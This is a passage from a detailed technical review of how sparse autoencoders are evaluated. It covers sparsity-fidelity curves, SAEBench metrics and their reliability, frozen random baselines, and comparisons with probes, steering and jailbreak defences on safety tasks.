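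The tests covered TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so it can use more latents on some inputs and fewer on others.

In the more realistic of two versions, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs had about the same fidelity score, explaining about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features (nearly 1,400), while the other three each recovered between 7% and 9% (fewer than 300).

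The recovered features were almost all among the most common, which partly explains how an SAE can miss so many and still score well. In the range of frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most features while adding little to its average error. The recovery figure counts all features equally, which may be too harsh for some uses but suits a search for rare behaviours.

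Feature frequency cannot be the whole explanation. In the other version, every feature was equally common, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. The features were recoverable, since TopK found 99.9% of them.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, but they did not test this directly. The result is a little surprising, since BatchTopK can adapt to the number of features present, which varies from sample to sample, usually between about 15 and 25.

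### Why do the two studies disagree?

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK and so didn't show that Matryoshka SAEs would beat it.

The data also differ in ways that should matter. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activations with small parts of its dictionary as well as the whole, which encourages it to keep general concepts in the smallest part. This helps when features form hierarchies, as most do in SynthSAEBench, but not when they are independent, as in Korznikov and colleagues' data. Their features are also much more crowded. The number present is 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 4% in SynthSAEBench, and a typical feature's overlap with its nearest neighbour is more than twice as large.

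But different data cannot be the full explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery as the average similarity between each feature and its closest match.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
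| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK came first again and Matryoshka came last, even though the features now formed hierarchies. Matryoshka did worse than BatchTopK and JumpReLU on recovery, whereas it beat both in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs.

Training details are a likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs have trouble with latents that almost never fire, so they added a new training term to revive them, which improved results most at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues used the settings from their own experiment. The SAEs may also have differed in size. A dictionary of 4,096 latents could not have an average similarity of 0.825 to all 16,384 features, so Korznikov and colleagues either used SAEs with more latents or averaged over latents instead of features.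 Either would make the two sets of scores hard to compare.

The table also supports using the curve to compare SAEs, though only modestly, because it covers just four designs. At an L0 of 20, the designs rank in the same order on explained variance and recovery, for a Kendall's tau of 1. At an L0 of 100, the two rankings differ only in the order of BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which are nearly tied on both measures, and tau is 0.67. A developer who chose from these four by fidelity would have chosen the best at recovery. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise a different problem, that recovery was low even where explained variance was high. A fidelity score can rank a set of SAEs correctly and still be a poor guide to how many features each one has found.

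All four designs also recovered features better at an L0 of 100 than at 20, although only 34 features are present on average. In the 50-feature data, however, too high an L0 produced mixtures, so the harm from a high L0 may depend on the data and the size of the dictionary. Both studies found that a low L0 is harmful.

Neither study shows which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artefact of their simplified data, because it did not carry over to a real language model. But TopK also won on SynthSAEBench, which suggests that independent features were not the only reason for its advantage.

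### What if concepts are not directions?

All of these experiments assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that every concept is a single direction and that activations are sums of such directions. The hypothesis is at best partly true of language models, which seem to represent some concepts as circles or other shapes that no single direction can capture. For those concepts, it isn't clear what a correct latent would be, so there may be no true dictionary for an SAE to recover.

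Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat SynthSAEBench as a minimum test. SAEs assume the linear hypothesis, so a design that fails when the hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a good argument against blaming all SAE failures on non-linear concepts. It is a weaker reason to trust the benchmark's ranking of designs, because a design could rank first on artificial data by relying on a regularity that language models lack.

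Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had to guess how many features to create, how strongly to correlate them, how much they should overlap and how deep the family trees should go. When they varied most of these settings, Matryoshka SAEs usually kept their lead in recovery while Matching Pursuit kept its lead in fidelity. But when they made each feature's strength vary much more from sample to sample, the oldest and simplest design, which penalises the total activity of the latents, had the highest MCC. Nobody knows how much the strengths of a language model's concepts vary, so we can't tell which artificial setup most resembles a real model.

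## Do sparsity-versus-fidelity rankings hold on interpretability benchmarks?

SAEBench scores an SAE on fidelity and on seven other tests that a good dictionary should do well on. Karvonen and colleagues ran it on more than 200 SAEs they had trained, covering seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences in scores. Most of their conclusions concern one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

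| Metric | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Checks how well the language model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a latent from examples, then use the description to predict which new passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Trains a classifier to detect a labelled concept, such as a person's profession, from only the one, two or five most relevant latents |
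| Absorption | Measures how much of a word's first letter is represented by latents other than the main ones for that letter |
| RAVEL | Edits latents to change one fact about something (Paris is in Japan) and checks that other facts survive (Parisians speak French) |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents linked to dangerous biology and checks that the model forgets it but keeps its other knowledge |
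| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes the latents most associated with a misleading cue from a biased classifier and measures how far its accuracy recovers |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes the latents that matter most for detecting one class and checks that detection of other classes is unharmed |

Suppose a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. It will partly learn to detect gender, so its accuracy on a balanced test might be 60%, compared with 90% for an unbiased classifier. If removing 20 gender-related SAE latents raises its accuracy to 72%, it has regained 12 of the 30 missing points, and the SAE's SCR score is 0.4.

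Of the eight metrics, only loss recovered is an axis of the usual sparsity-versus-fidelity plot. The other seven are also proxies, but they are closer to what people want to use SAEs for.

### The curve's order and the benchmark's order

At an L0 below 100, the seven designs differed clearly in fidelity. BatchTopK had the highest, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. ReLU is the original design, and P-annealing gradually changes its sparsity penalty during training. At an L0 between 100 and 500, all the designs except P-annealing and ReLU had about the same fidelity.

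Matryoshka ranked fifth of seven on the sparsity-fidelity curve but had the best scores on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, mostly at L0 values between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues reported that it led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. Above an L0 of 200, it often had no advantage. Among designs without nested dictionaries, Gated SAEs had better fidelity than P-annealing SAEs but consistently more absorption.

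The ranking held for ReLU, which had the worst fidelity and also scored below every other design on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The one exception was detecting a concept from a single latent, where large ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best.

A ranking can be mostly right and still put the wrong design first. If Matryoshka moved from fifth place to first and the other six designs kept their order, only four of the 21 pairs would change, for a Kendall's tau of 0.62. But one of those pairs is Matryoshka and the former leader, the comparison that matters most to someone choosing a single design. Matryoshka's nested training also sets it apart from the other designs, so the proxy may fail for it, much as an old surrogate endpoint may fail for a drug with a new mechanism.

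### Larger dictionaries

An SAE with more latents usually has a better sparsity-fidelity curve. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000, loss-recovered and automated interpretability scores generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. They call this worsening with size "inverse scaling". In the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind trained separately, fidelity also improved between 16,000 and a million latents, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

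A likely reason is that a larger dictionary splits a general concept into narrower ones, so no small group of latents covers it. For SCR, another possible explanation is that removing 20 latents takes away a smaller share of a larger dictionary, so the same edit may do less. Karvonen and colleagues therefore varied the number removed from 5 to 500, and most designs still did worse with the larger dictionary. The largest dictionary may also have had too little training data, since all sizes were trained on the same amount.

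### Auditing the benchmark

These results depend on how reliable the metrics are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench, audited five of the eight metrics and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. The audit left out absorption, because it measures one fault rather than overall quality, and unlearning, because it needs a chat model.

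The first check was to run each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. The SAE doesn't change, so any spread in its scores is noise. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, Chanin calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the gap is reliable at the 95% level:

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s.

The factor of 2.776 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

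A second check used four very different SAEs, one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka at each of 50 and 100 active latents. Chanin tested them at intervals during training on 1.5 billion tokens. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table is the spread between the four SAEs' average scores divided by the typical fluctuation in one SAE's score between checkpoints.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Signal-to-noise ratio |
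|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | – | – | 14.2 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 4.2 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 3.5–3.9 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 | 3.0–3.9 |

Reconstruction error separated the four SAEs far more cleanly than any of the quality metrics did. This makes it attractive to optimise, since a researcher can see a small improvement after one run, but repeatable readings don't make it a measure of quality.

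TPP is noisiest when few latents are removed. Karvonen and colleagues based their main comparisons on removing 20 latents. At that setting, the audited SAE's average TPP score was 0.045, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The smallest reliable difference is therefore about 0.063, which is larger than the score itself.

### Why SCR and TPP failed

SCR and TPP scores can fall as an SAE trains, which is a worse problem than noise because averaging doesn't remove it. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP scores fell during training for all four SAEs. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with the standard 10 latents removed, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the rest of a 1.5-billion-token run, the faster decline adds up to about 0.09, three times the smallest reliable difference.

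Chanin takes this as a clear sign of a bad metric, because more training ought to give a better SAE. But longer training could make an SAE split or absorb more concepts, in which case a falling score would be correct. Settling this requires SAEs whose true quality is known.

Chanin therefore rebuilt sparse probing, SCR and TPP for SynthSAEBench, the artificial data with 16,384 known features. He then scored 35 trained SAEs and one perfect SAE, whose latents were the 4,096 most common features. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

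One possible reason is that SCR removes a fixed number of latents. A perfect SAE may hold the misleading cue in one or two latents, so when SCR removes 10, the other eight or nine removals can only take away information that the classifier needs. This would explain why better SAEs tended to score worse when more latents were removed. Across the trained SAEs, Spearman's rho between SCR and the true quality of the latents' directions fell from 0.65 with 10 latents removed to −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500.

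With 10 latents removed, TPP had almost no correlation with the quality of the directions (−0.03) and a negative correlation with how accurately the latents fired (−0.69). Removing 500 latents raised the correlation with direction quality to 0.60, but at that setting TPP falls during training on a real model, and no setting passed both checks.

The case against SCR at small settings is less clear. A correlation of 0.65 is respectable and falls within sparse probing's range of 0.49 to 0.87 on features the SAEs could have learned. Chanin also found that SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variations of the artificial data, but each variation had only five trained SAEs, so these correlations are very imprecise. SCR with 10 or 20 latents may still sort mediocre SAEs, but it can't be trusted to recognise a very good one, which is what researchers are trying to build.

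Sparse probing passed these checks, but its scores hit a ceiling. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy on nearly every trained SAE, although the average similarity between the SAEs' latents and the true features was only 0.56 to 0.79.

### Most of the surviving metrics ignore half of the SAE

Chanin also deliberately damaged a Gemma Scope SAE. One version had an intact encoder but shuffled decoder directions, so each latent fired at the right times but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

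| Version | Sparse probing, five latents | Interpretability | RAVEL | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability didn't detect the shuffled decoder, because neither uses the decoder. That's fine for someone who only wants a detector, but it's a serious gap for someone who wants to edit a model's behaviour, and dropping SCR and TPP makes it wider. Of the audited metrics that remain, only RAVEL tests whether a latent's direction has the effect its activations suggest. Ordinary reconstruction error would also have exposed the shuffled decoder immediately.

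In the last row, an SAE with random weights scored 0.744 on sparse probing, so a score in the 0.70s doesn't show that an SAE has learned anything.

### What is left of SAEBench's findings

If we drop SCR and TPP entirely, as Chanin recommends, the main findings fare differently.

| Finding | Original support | Support without SCR and TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka is better than its curve suggests | Absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR, TPP | Absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing |
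| ReLU is worst on the curve and elsewhere | Loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP | Loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL |
| Larger dictionaries separate concepts less well | Absorption, SCR, and TPP for Gemma Scope | Absorption |
| Matryoshka improves with dictionary size | Mainly SCR | Little, since its absorption got slightly worse |

The first finding still holds, but Matryoshka now leads on three of six metrics rather than five of eight, and the three leads vary in strength. The lead on absorption is large, and it fits both the theory of why absorption happens and the low rate at which Matryoshka's general latents fail to activate. But this metric covers only the first letters of words, and Matryoshka training was designed to fix this kind of fault. RAVEL gives repeatable scores, but nobody has checked it against known features, because it needs a real language model to edit. The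 lead on sparse probing is the weakest. Karvonen and colleagues say the metric barely separates the designs, and with a single latent, a difference of less than 0.035 between one run each of two SAEs means little.

The result about Gated and P-annealing SAEs also holds, because it concerned only absorption and fidelity. So the claim that the curve can rank designs wrongly doesn't depend on the two discredited metrics. Inverse scaling is less well supported, because absorption is now the only evidence for it. One measure of how SAEs handle spelling is weak evidence for a general claim about dictionary size.

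SAEBench's results had already hinted that its metrics depend on which model is tested. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, while the fidelity results stayed much the same. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent professions and similar concepts too weakly for the tests to work. That's plausible, but it also favors the benchmark, because it attributes the lost advantage to the model rather than to the metric.

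### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Two metrics can rank SAEs differently because they measure different things or because one of them is mostly noise. Chanin calculated Spearman's rho between the rankings from different metrics. The average was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08, almost no agreement, for four similar ones. The similar SAEs were all Matryoshka SAEs and differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, from one to four.

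For the similar SAEs, noise could account for nearly all of the disagreement. Chanin trained each of the four versions from three random seeds, so we can check whether a metric ranks the versions the same way when they are retrained. Reconstruction error gave the same order every time, for a rho of 1. Rho was 0.67 for automated interpretability, −0.20 for SCR with 10 latents, and −0.33 for the original one-latent sparse probing. Chanin listed 34 scores in all, counting metrics at several settings, and their average rho is 0.24. Without reconstruction error and five other basic measures, the average is 0.09.

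So scores on different quality metrics correlated about as weakly as scores on the same metric before and after retraining. The comparison is rough, because the figure of 0.08 comes from 17 of the scores and a single seed. Retraining also produces a new SAE, which may be better or worse, and two good metrics applied to the same SAE should both reflect that change. Still, a rho of 0.08 is no evidence that the metrics measure different things. If a researcher tests four similar SAEs once and reports the best one, the winner on most of these metrics is determined by the random seed.

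One disagreement looks real. Reconstruction error favoured one nested dictionary per step in all three seeds, while the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with five latents favoured two in all three. If a metric's winner were random, the same version would win in all three seeds with a probability of 1 in 16. Both are among the seven scores on which the versions differed by clearly more than the noise, so the curve and a fairly reliable quality metric favour different versions.

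The rank correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs is less likely to be due to noise. If a metric has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, fluctuations during training account for only about a fifth of its variation at a single checkpoint. Chance could still have affected the result, because Chanin trained each SAE only once and four items is very few for a rank correlation. But the four SAEs also differed in sparsity, and different metrics are known to give higher scores at different sparsity levels. In SAEBench, automated interpretability scores were often higher at low L0, while RAVEL and TPP scores were higher at high L0. Two valid metrics could therefore rank an SAE with 50 active latents and one with 100 in opposite orders.

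### SAEs with frozen random parts

If a high score shows that an SAE has found a model's concepts, then an SAE that is prevented from learning them should score much lower. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on real language models in the same paper as their 3,200-feature experiment. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three handicapped versions:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value.
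- With a frozen encoder, the pattern each latent responds to stays random, and training adjusts only its threshold and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing (RAVEL) |
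|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (given there as 0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing and editing figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every benchmark. The frozen decoder did well at probing but was much worse at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did well at editing but lost six points at probing.

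The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary concept having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. The decoder's latents therefore can't closely match the model's concepts, but they can match them partly. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction still has a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to it, which training can aim freely. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the starting direction is nearly at right angles to any given concept, so a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that concept. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

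A stricter version partly answers this objection. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Mostly random directions can evidently support a lot of successful editing, at least when the encoder is free to learn.

They also compared trained and frozen SAEs on another layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, for 30 comparisons in all. The trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30, probing accuracy in 21 and editing scores in 20. With only three seeds per SAE, a result that isn't significant may reflect too little data, so it is too strong to say that the frozen SAE "matches" the trained one in the other third. Editing was also a poor test outside the first layer. All versions scored between 0.48 and 0.53 there, and an edit that changed nothing would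 score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave every other fact alone.

As in Chanin's audit, the fidelity axis separated the SAEs most clearly, but this time it ranked them correctly. It put the trained SAE above its frozen counterpart in all 30 comparisons, while probing and editing each failed to separate about a third of the pairs. This held only between SAEs of the same design, since soft-frozen SAEs explained as much variance as fully trained ReLU SAEs. The curve is good for detecting an SAE that has learned less than others of its design, but less reliable for choosing between SAEs that all reconstruct well.

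The narrow range of the probing scores may be the most useful result for comparing designs. Random guessing scores 0.50, and Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 by probing the model's raw activations at the same layer, without an SAE. A trained SAE scores 0.72. If replacing its learned directions with random ones lowers the score by only 0.03, then a 0.03 gain from a new design is only weak evidence that the design is better.

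### Do interpretable SAEs steer better?

People also use SAEs to steer a model, by adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding a "cake" latent, for example, should make it write about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents with clearer descriptions are better for steering. They used 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six sparsity levels on each of three language models.

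The interpretability score comes from SAEBench. For steering, a language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, being relevant to the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

Kendall's tau between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. Noise probably lowered this agreement. Each SAE's interpretability score was an average over only 100 latents, a tenth as many as in Chanin's audit, so the smallest reliable difference would be about three times as large, roughly 0.05.

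The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. At an L0 of about 50, tau was 0.54, meaning the SAE with the higher interpretability score was the better one 77% of the time. Tau fell to 0.18 at L0 values of 160 and 320, and was slightly negative at 520 and 820, although those last two results could easily be chance. This is mildly encouraging, since most people use SAEs at the sparse end. But each of these groups mixed SAEs from three language models, and if one model is both easier to interpret and easier to steer, that alone would raise tau. The figures for single models, which ran from 0.22 to 0.46, mixed sparsity levels instead. Wang and colleagues don't report results for comparing designs within one model at one sparsity level, which is the choice a developer would face. With five SAEs in each such group, those results would be very uncertain anyway.

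To find latents that steer well, they then picked those that most changed the model's confidence in its next word when amplified. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.13 to 0.33. Interpretability no longer predicted how much an SAE gained (tau of −0.07), and they conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness is even wider for the latents that steer best.

That conclusion is too strong, because they measured the gain as a percentage of each SAE's original score, which favours SAEs that started with low scores. An SAE going from 0.10 to 0.20 gains 100%, while one going from 0.20 to 0.30 gains 50% but is still the better one to use. Interpretability could therefore predict which SAE ends up steering best even if it doesn't predict the percentage gain.

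## Have sparse autoencoders with better curves done better on safety tasks?

SAEs can do worse than simpler tools on a practical task even if SAEs with better sparsity-versus-fidelity curves do better than those with worse ones, so the two comparisons need separate evidence. Researchers have compared SAEs with other methods many times since 2024, and SAEs have mostly done worse at detecting concepts and at steering, with some exceptions. Far fewer have tested whether a better curve helps. They found little or no benefit, but most of their tests were indirect.

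### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs could help detect users who want help with something harmful. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a mid-sized open model. Their 4,046 training examples mixed harmful and harmless requests, and some of the harmful ones included text meant to get around the model's refusals. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used different methods of getting around refusals. They also included harmless requests involving alarming text, such as asking the model to repeat it in capitals.

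The team expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar examples. A linear probe trained directly on the activations can use any accidental difference between the two classes. A probe that uses only a few latents, each standing for one concept, should be less able to do so.

The linear probe generalized better than the probes on sparse autoencoder latents. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. No single latent could fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they also classified new examples of the same kind almost perfectly, but they did distinctly worse out of distribution.

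Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs lacked chat-specific concepts, because their training data contained no replies written by the model. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with probes on the original activations, the AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test examples but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set. The SAE had lost information that the probes needed mainly for out-of-distribution prompts, and an SAE with better average fidelity might also have lost it.

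### Do SAEs add anything to a researcher's toolkit?

Harmful intent might just be an unlucky choice of concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for an SAE advantage in four difficult conditions:

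- scarce data, with as few as two training examples
- unbalanced classes, with as little as 5% of the examples in one class
- noisy labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped
- shifted data, such as test examples translated into another language

With this many datasets and SAEs, some SAE will beat the other methods on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues use a design they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they pick whichever of five standard methods has the best validation score and record its score on separate test data. They then add SAE probes to the set, repeat the procedure, and take the change in test score as the SAEs' contribution.

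In ordinary conditions, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAEs also gave no average improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In the other two conditions the validation data would have been misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average. One latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase.

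These probes read only the last token of each text. Earlier work had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's highest value across the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the standard methods were still reading only the last token. After they added a baseline that learns which tokens to pay attention to, the share fell to 8.7%, so most of the apparent gain had come from giving the SAE more of the text.

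### Steering, unlearning and resisting jailbreaks

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of detecting and steering towards 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. It scored steering from 0 to 2, using the same combination of three ratings that Wang and colleagues later used for their 90 SAEs.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
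| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, beat SAEs on both tasks. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. Prompting, which means asking a model in words, beat SAEs by even more at steering.

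The last two rows use the same SAEs. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the poor detection result came from inaccurate automatic descriptions. Choosing it this way didn't help steering. Linear probes were also near the top at detection and near the bottom at steering, so success at one of these tasks doesn't reliably predict success at the other.

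Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They matched latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several topics, their SAEs came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but stayed below prompting. Some of the improvement may come from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, and they took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on the new concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen still think steering is mainly a research tool, since it works by damaging the model in a controlled way.

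Results on unlearning also depend on how researchers use the SAE. Farrell and colleagues, in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), looked for latents that fire often on text about dangerous biology but rarely on text about other biology, and set each one to a negative value whenever it fired. RMU, a method that retrains the model itself, worked better. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changed the SAE procedure and reports that the new version keeps more of the model's safe knowledge than either earlier approach.

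The best recent result for SAEs on a safety task is a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares the latents active on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. The defence selects the latents that change most reliably and shifts them back while the model is answering. The paper tests it against difference-in-means steering on the ordinary activations, under an attack that keeps rewriting its prompts in response to the model's answers. With no usefulness measure allowed to fall by more than 25 points, the SAE defence raised Llama 3.1 8B's safety score from 0.17 to 0.67, while ordinary steering reached 0.18. On Gemma 2 9B, the SAE defence raised the score from 0.19 to 0.34, while ordinary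 steering reached 0.22.

Once the latents and strengths are fixed, this defence amounts to adding one constant vector to the activations, so the SAE's contribution is finding a better vector. The chosen latents aren't easy to interpret. The top 25 for Llama include some with descriptions about musicians and healthy drinks. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the defence did worse than a fine-tuning method that used about twice as much training data. The fine-tuning method scored 79.5 for safety and 83.1 for usefulness, while the SAE defence scored 70.4 and 79.5 at its 10-point limit.

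### Did a better curve help?

None of the comparisons with probes, prompts or fine-tuning answers this. It takes several SAEs with different curves and the same task.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, scoring each at the sparsity level where its average was highest. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, concludes that improvements in reconstruction at a fixed sparsity don't seem to have carried over to probing.

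The comparison supports that conclusion only weakly, because it ordered the designs by release date rather than by their curves. In SAEBench's ranking for an L0 below 100, the newer design has better fidelity in only 11 of the 20 pairs with different release dates. Eight designs are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Larger dictionaries usually have better curves, but the same study found that dictionary size made little difference to how well probes worked. For this task, SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, although the curves treat a lower L0 as better.

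*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives a more direct before-and-after comparison. Fine-tuning an existing SAE for Pythia-160M improved its reconstruction but barely changed probe accuracy, which averaged 93.69% before and 93.71% after. Accuracy on each of the eight tasks changed by at most 0.3 points. The paper presents this only as a check that better reconstruction does no harm. The probes could use every latent in the dictionary, which probably makes them less sensitive to how well the SAE separates concepts.

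Assogba and colleagues tried 13 Gemma Scope SAEs with different sparsity levels in their jailbreak defence. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error consistently predicted how well the defence traded off safety and usefulness. These SAEs mostly differ in their position along a sparsity-reconstruction curve, so the result is evidence against relying on those two metrics to choose a point on the curve. It doesn't show whether an SAE design with a better curve would make a better defence.

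*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares how well six SAEs at one place in Gemma 3 1B predict the combined effect of several latents on the model's behaviour. Reconstruction error barely correlated with predicting the wrong direction of effect (between −0.11 and −0.01 for three behaviours), while a measure designed for combined effects had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. But each correlation pools 1,800 results for individual prompts, so differences between prompts could hide a difference between the SAEs.

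Fidelity was more useful in a study of image models. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses SAEs to steer CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An SAE trained on general images reconstructed some unfamiliar datasets badly, and steering with it could make classifying them much less accurate. Turning steering off when reconstruction error was high brought accuracy back towards the unsteered level, while keeping most of the gains on datasets the SAE reconstructed well. Assogba and colleagues also expect very poor reconstruction to hurt. Measuring fidelity can therefore reveal that an SAE is unsuitable for the data, even if it can't show which of several adequate SAEs is best.

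### A fault that L0 hides

Smith and colleagues advise researchers to "focus much less on hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs", where hill-climbing means making repeated small changes to a design to improve its curve. They recommend working on known faults instead, especially those that limit SAEs' performance on practical tasks, and cite Matryoshka training's progress on absorption as a good example.

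Their post also reports that some latents in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs fire on more than about 10% of tokens and often have no clear meaning. L0 doesn't discourage this, because it depends only on the average firing rate. Two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens add as much to L0 as one that fires on 19.9% and another that fires on 0.1%.

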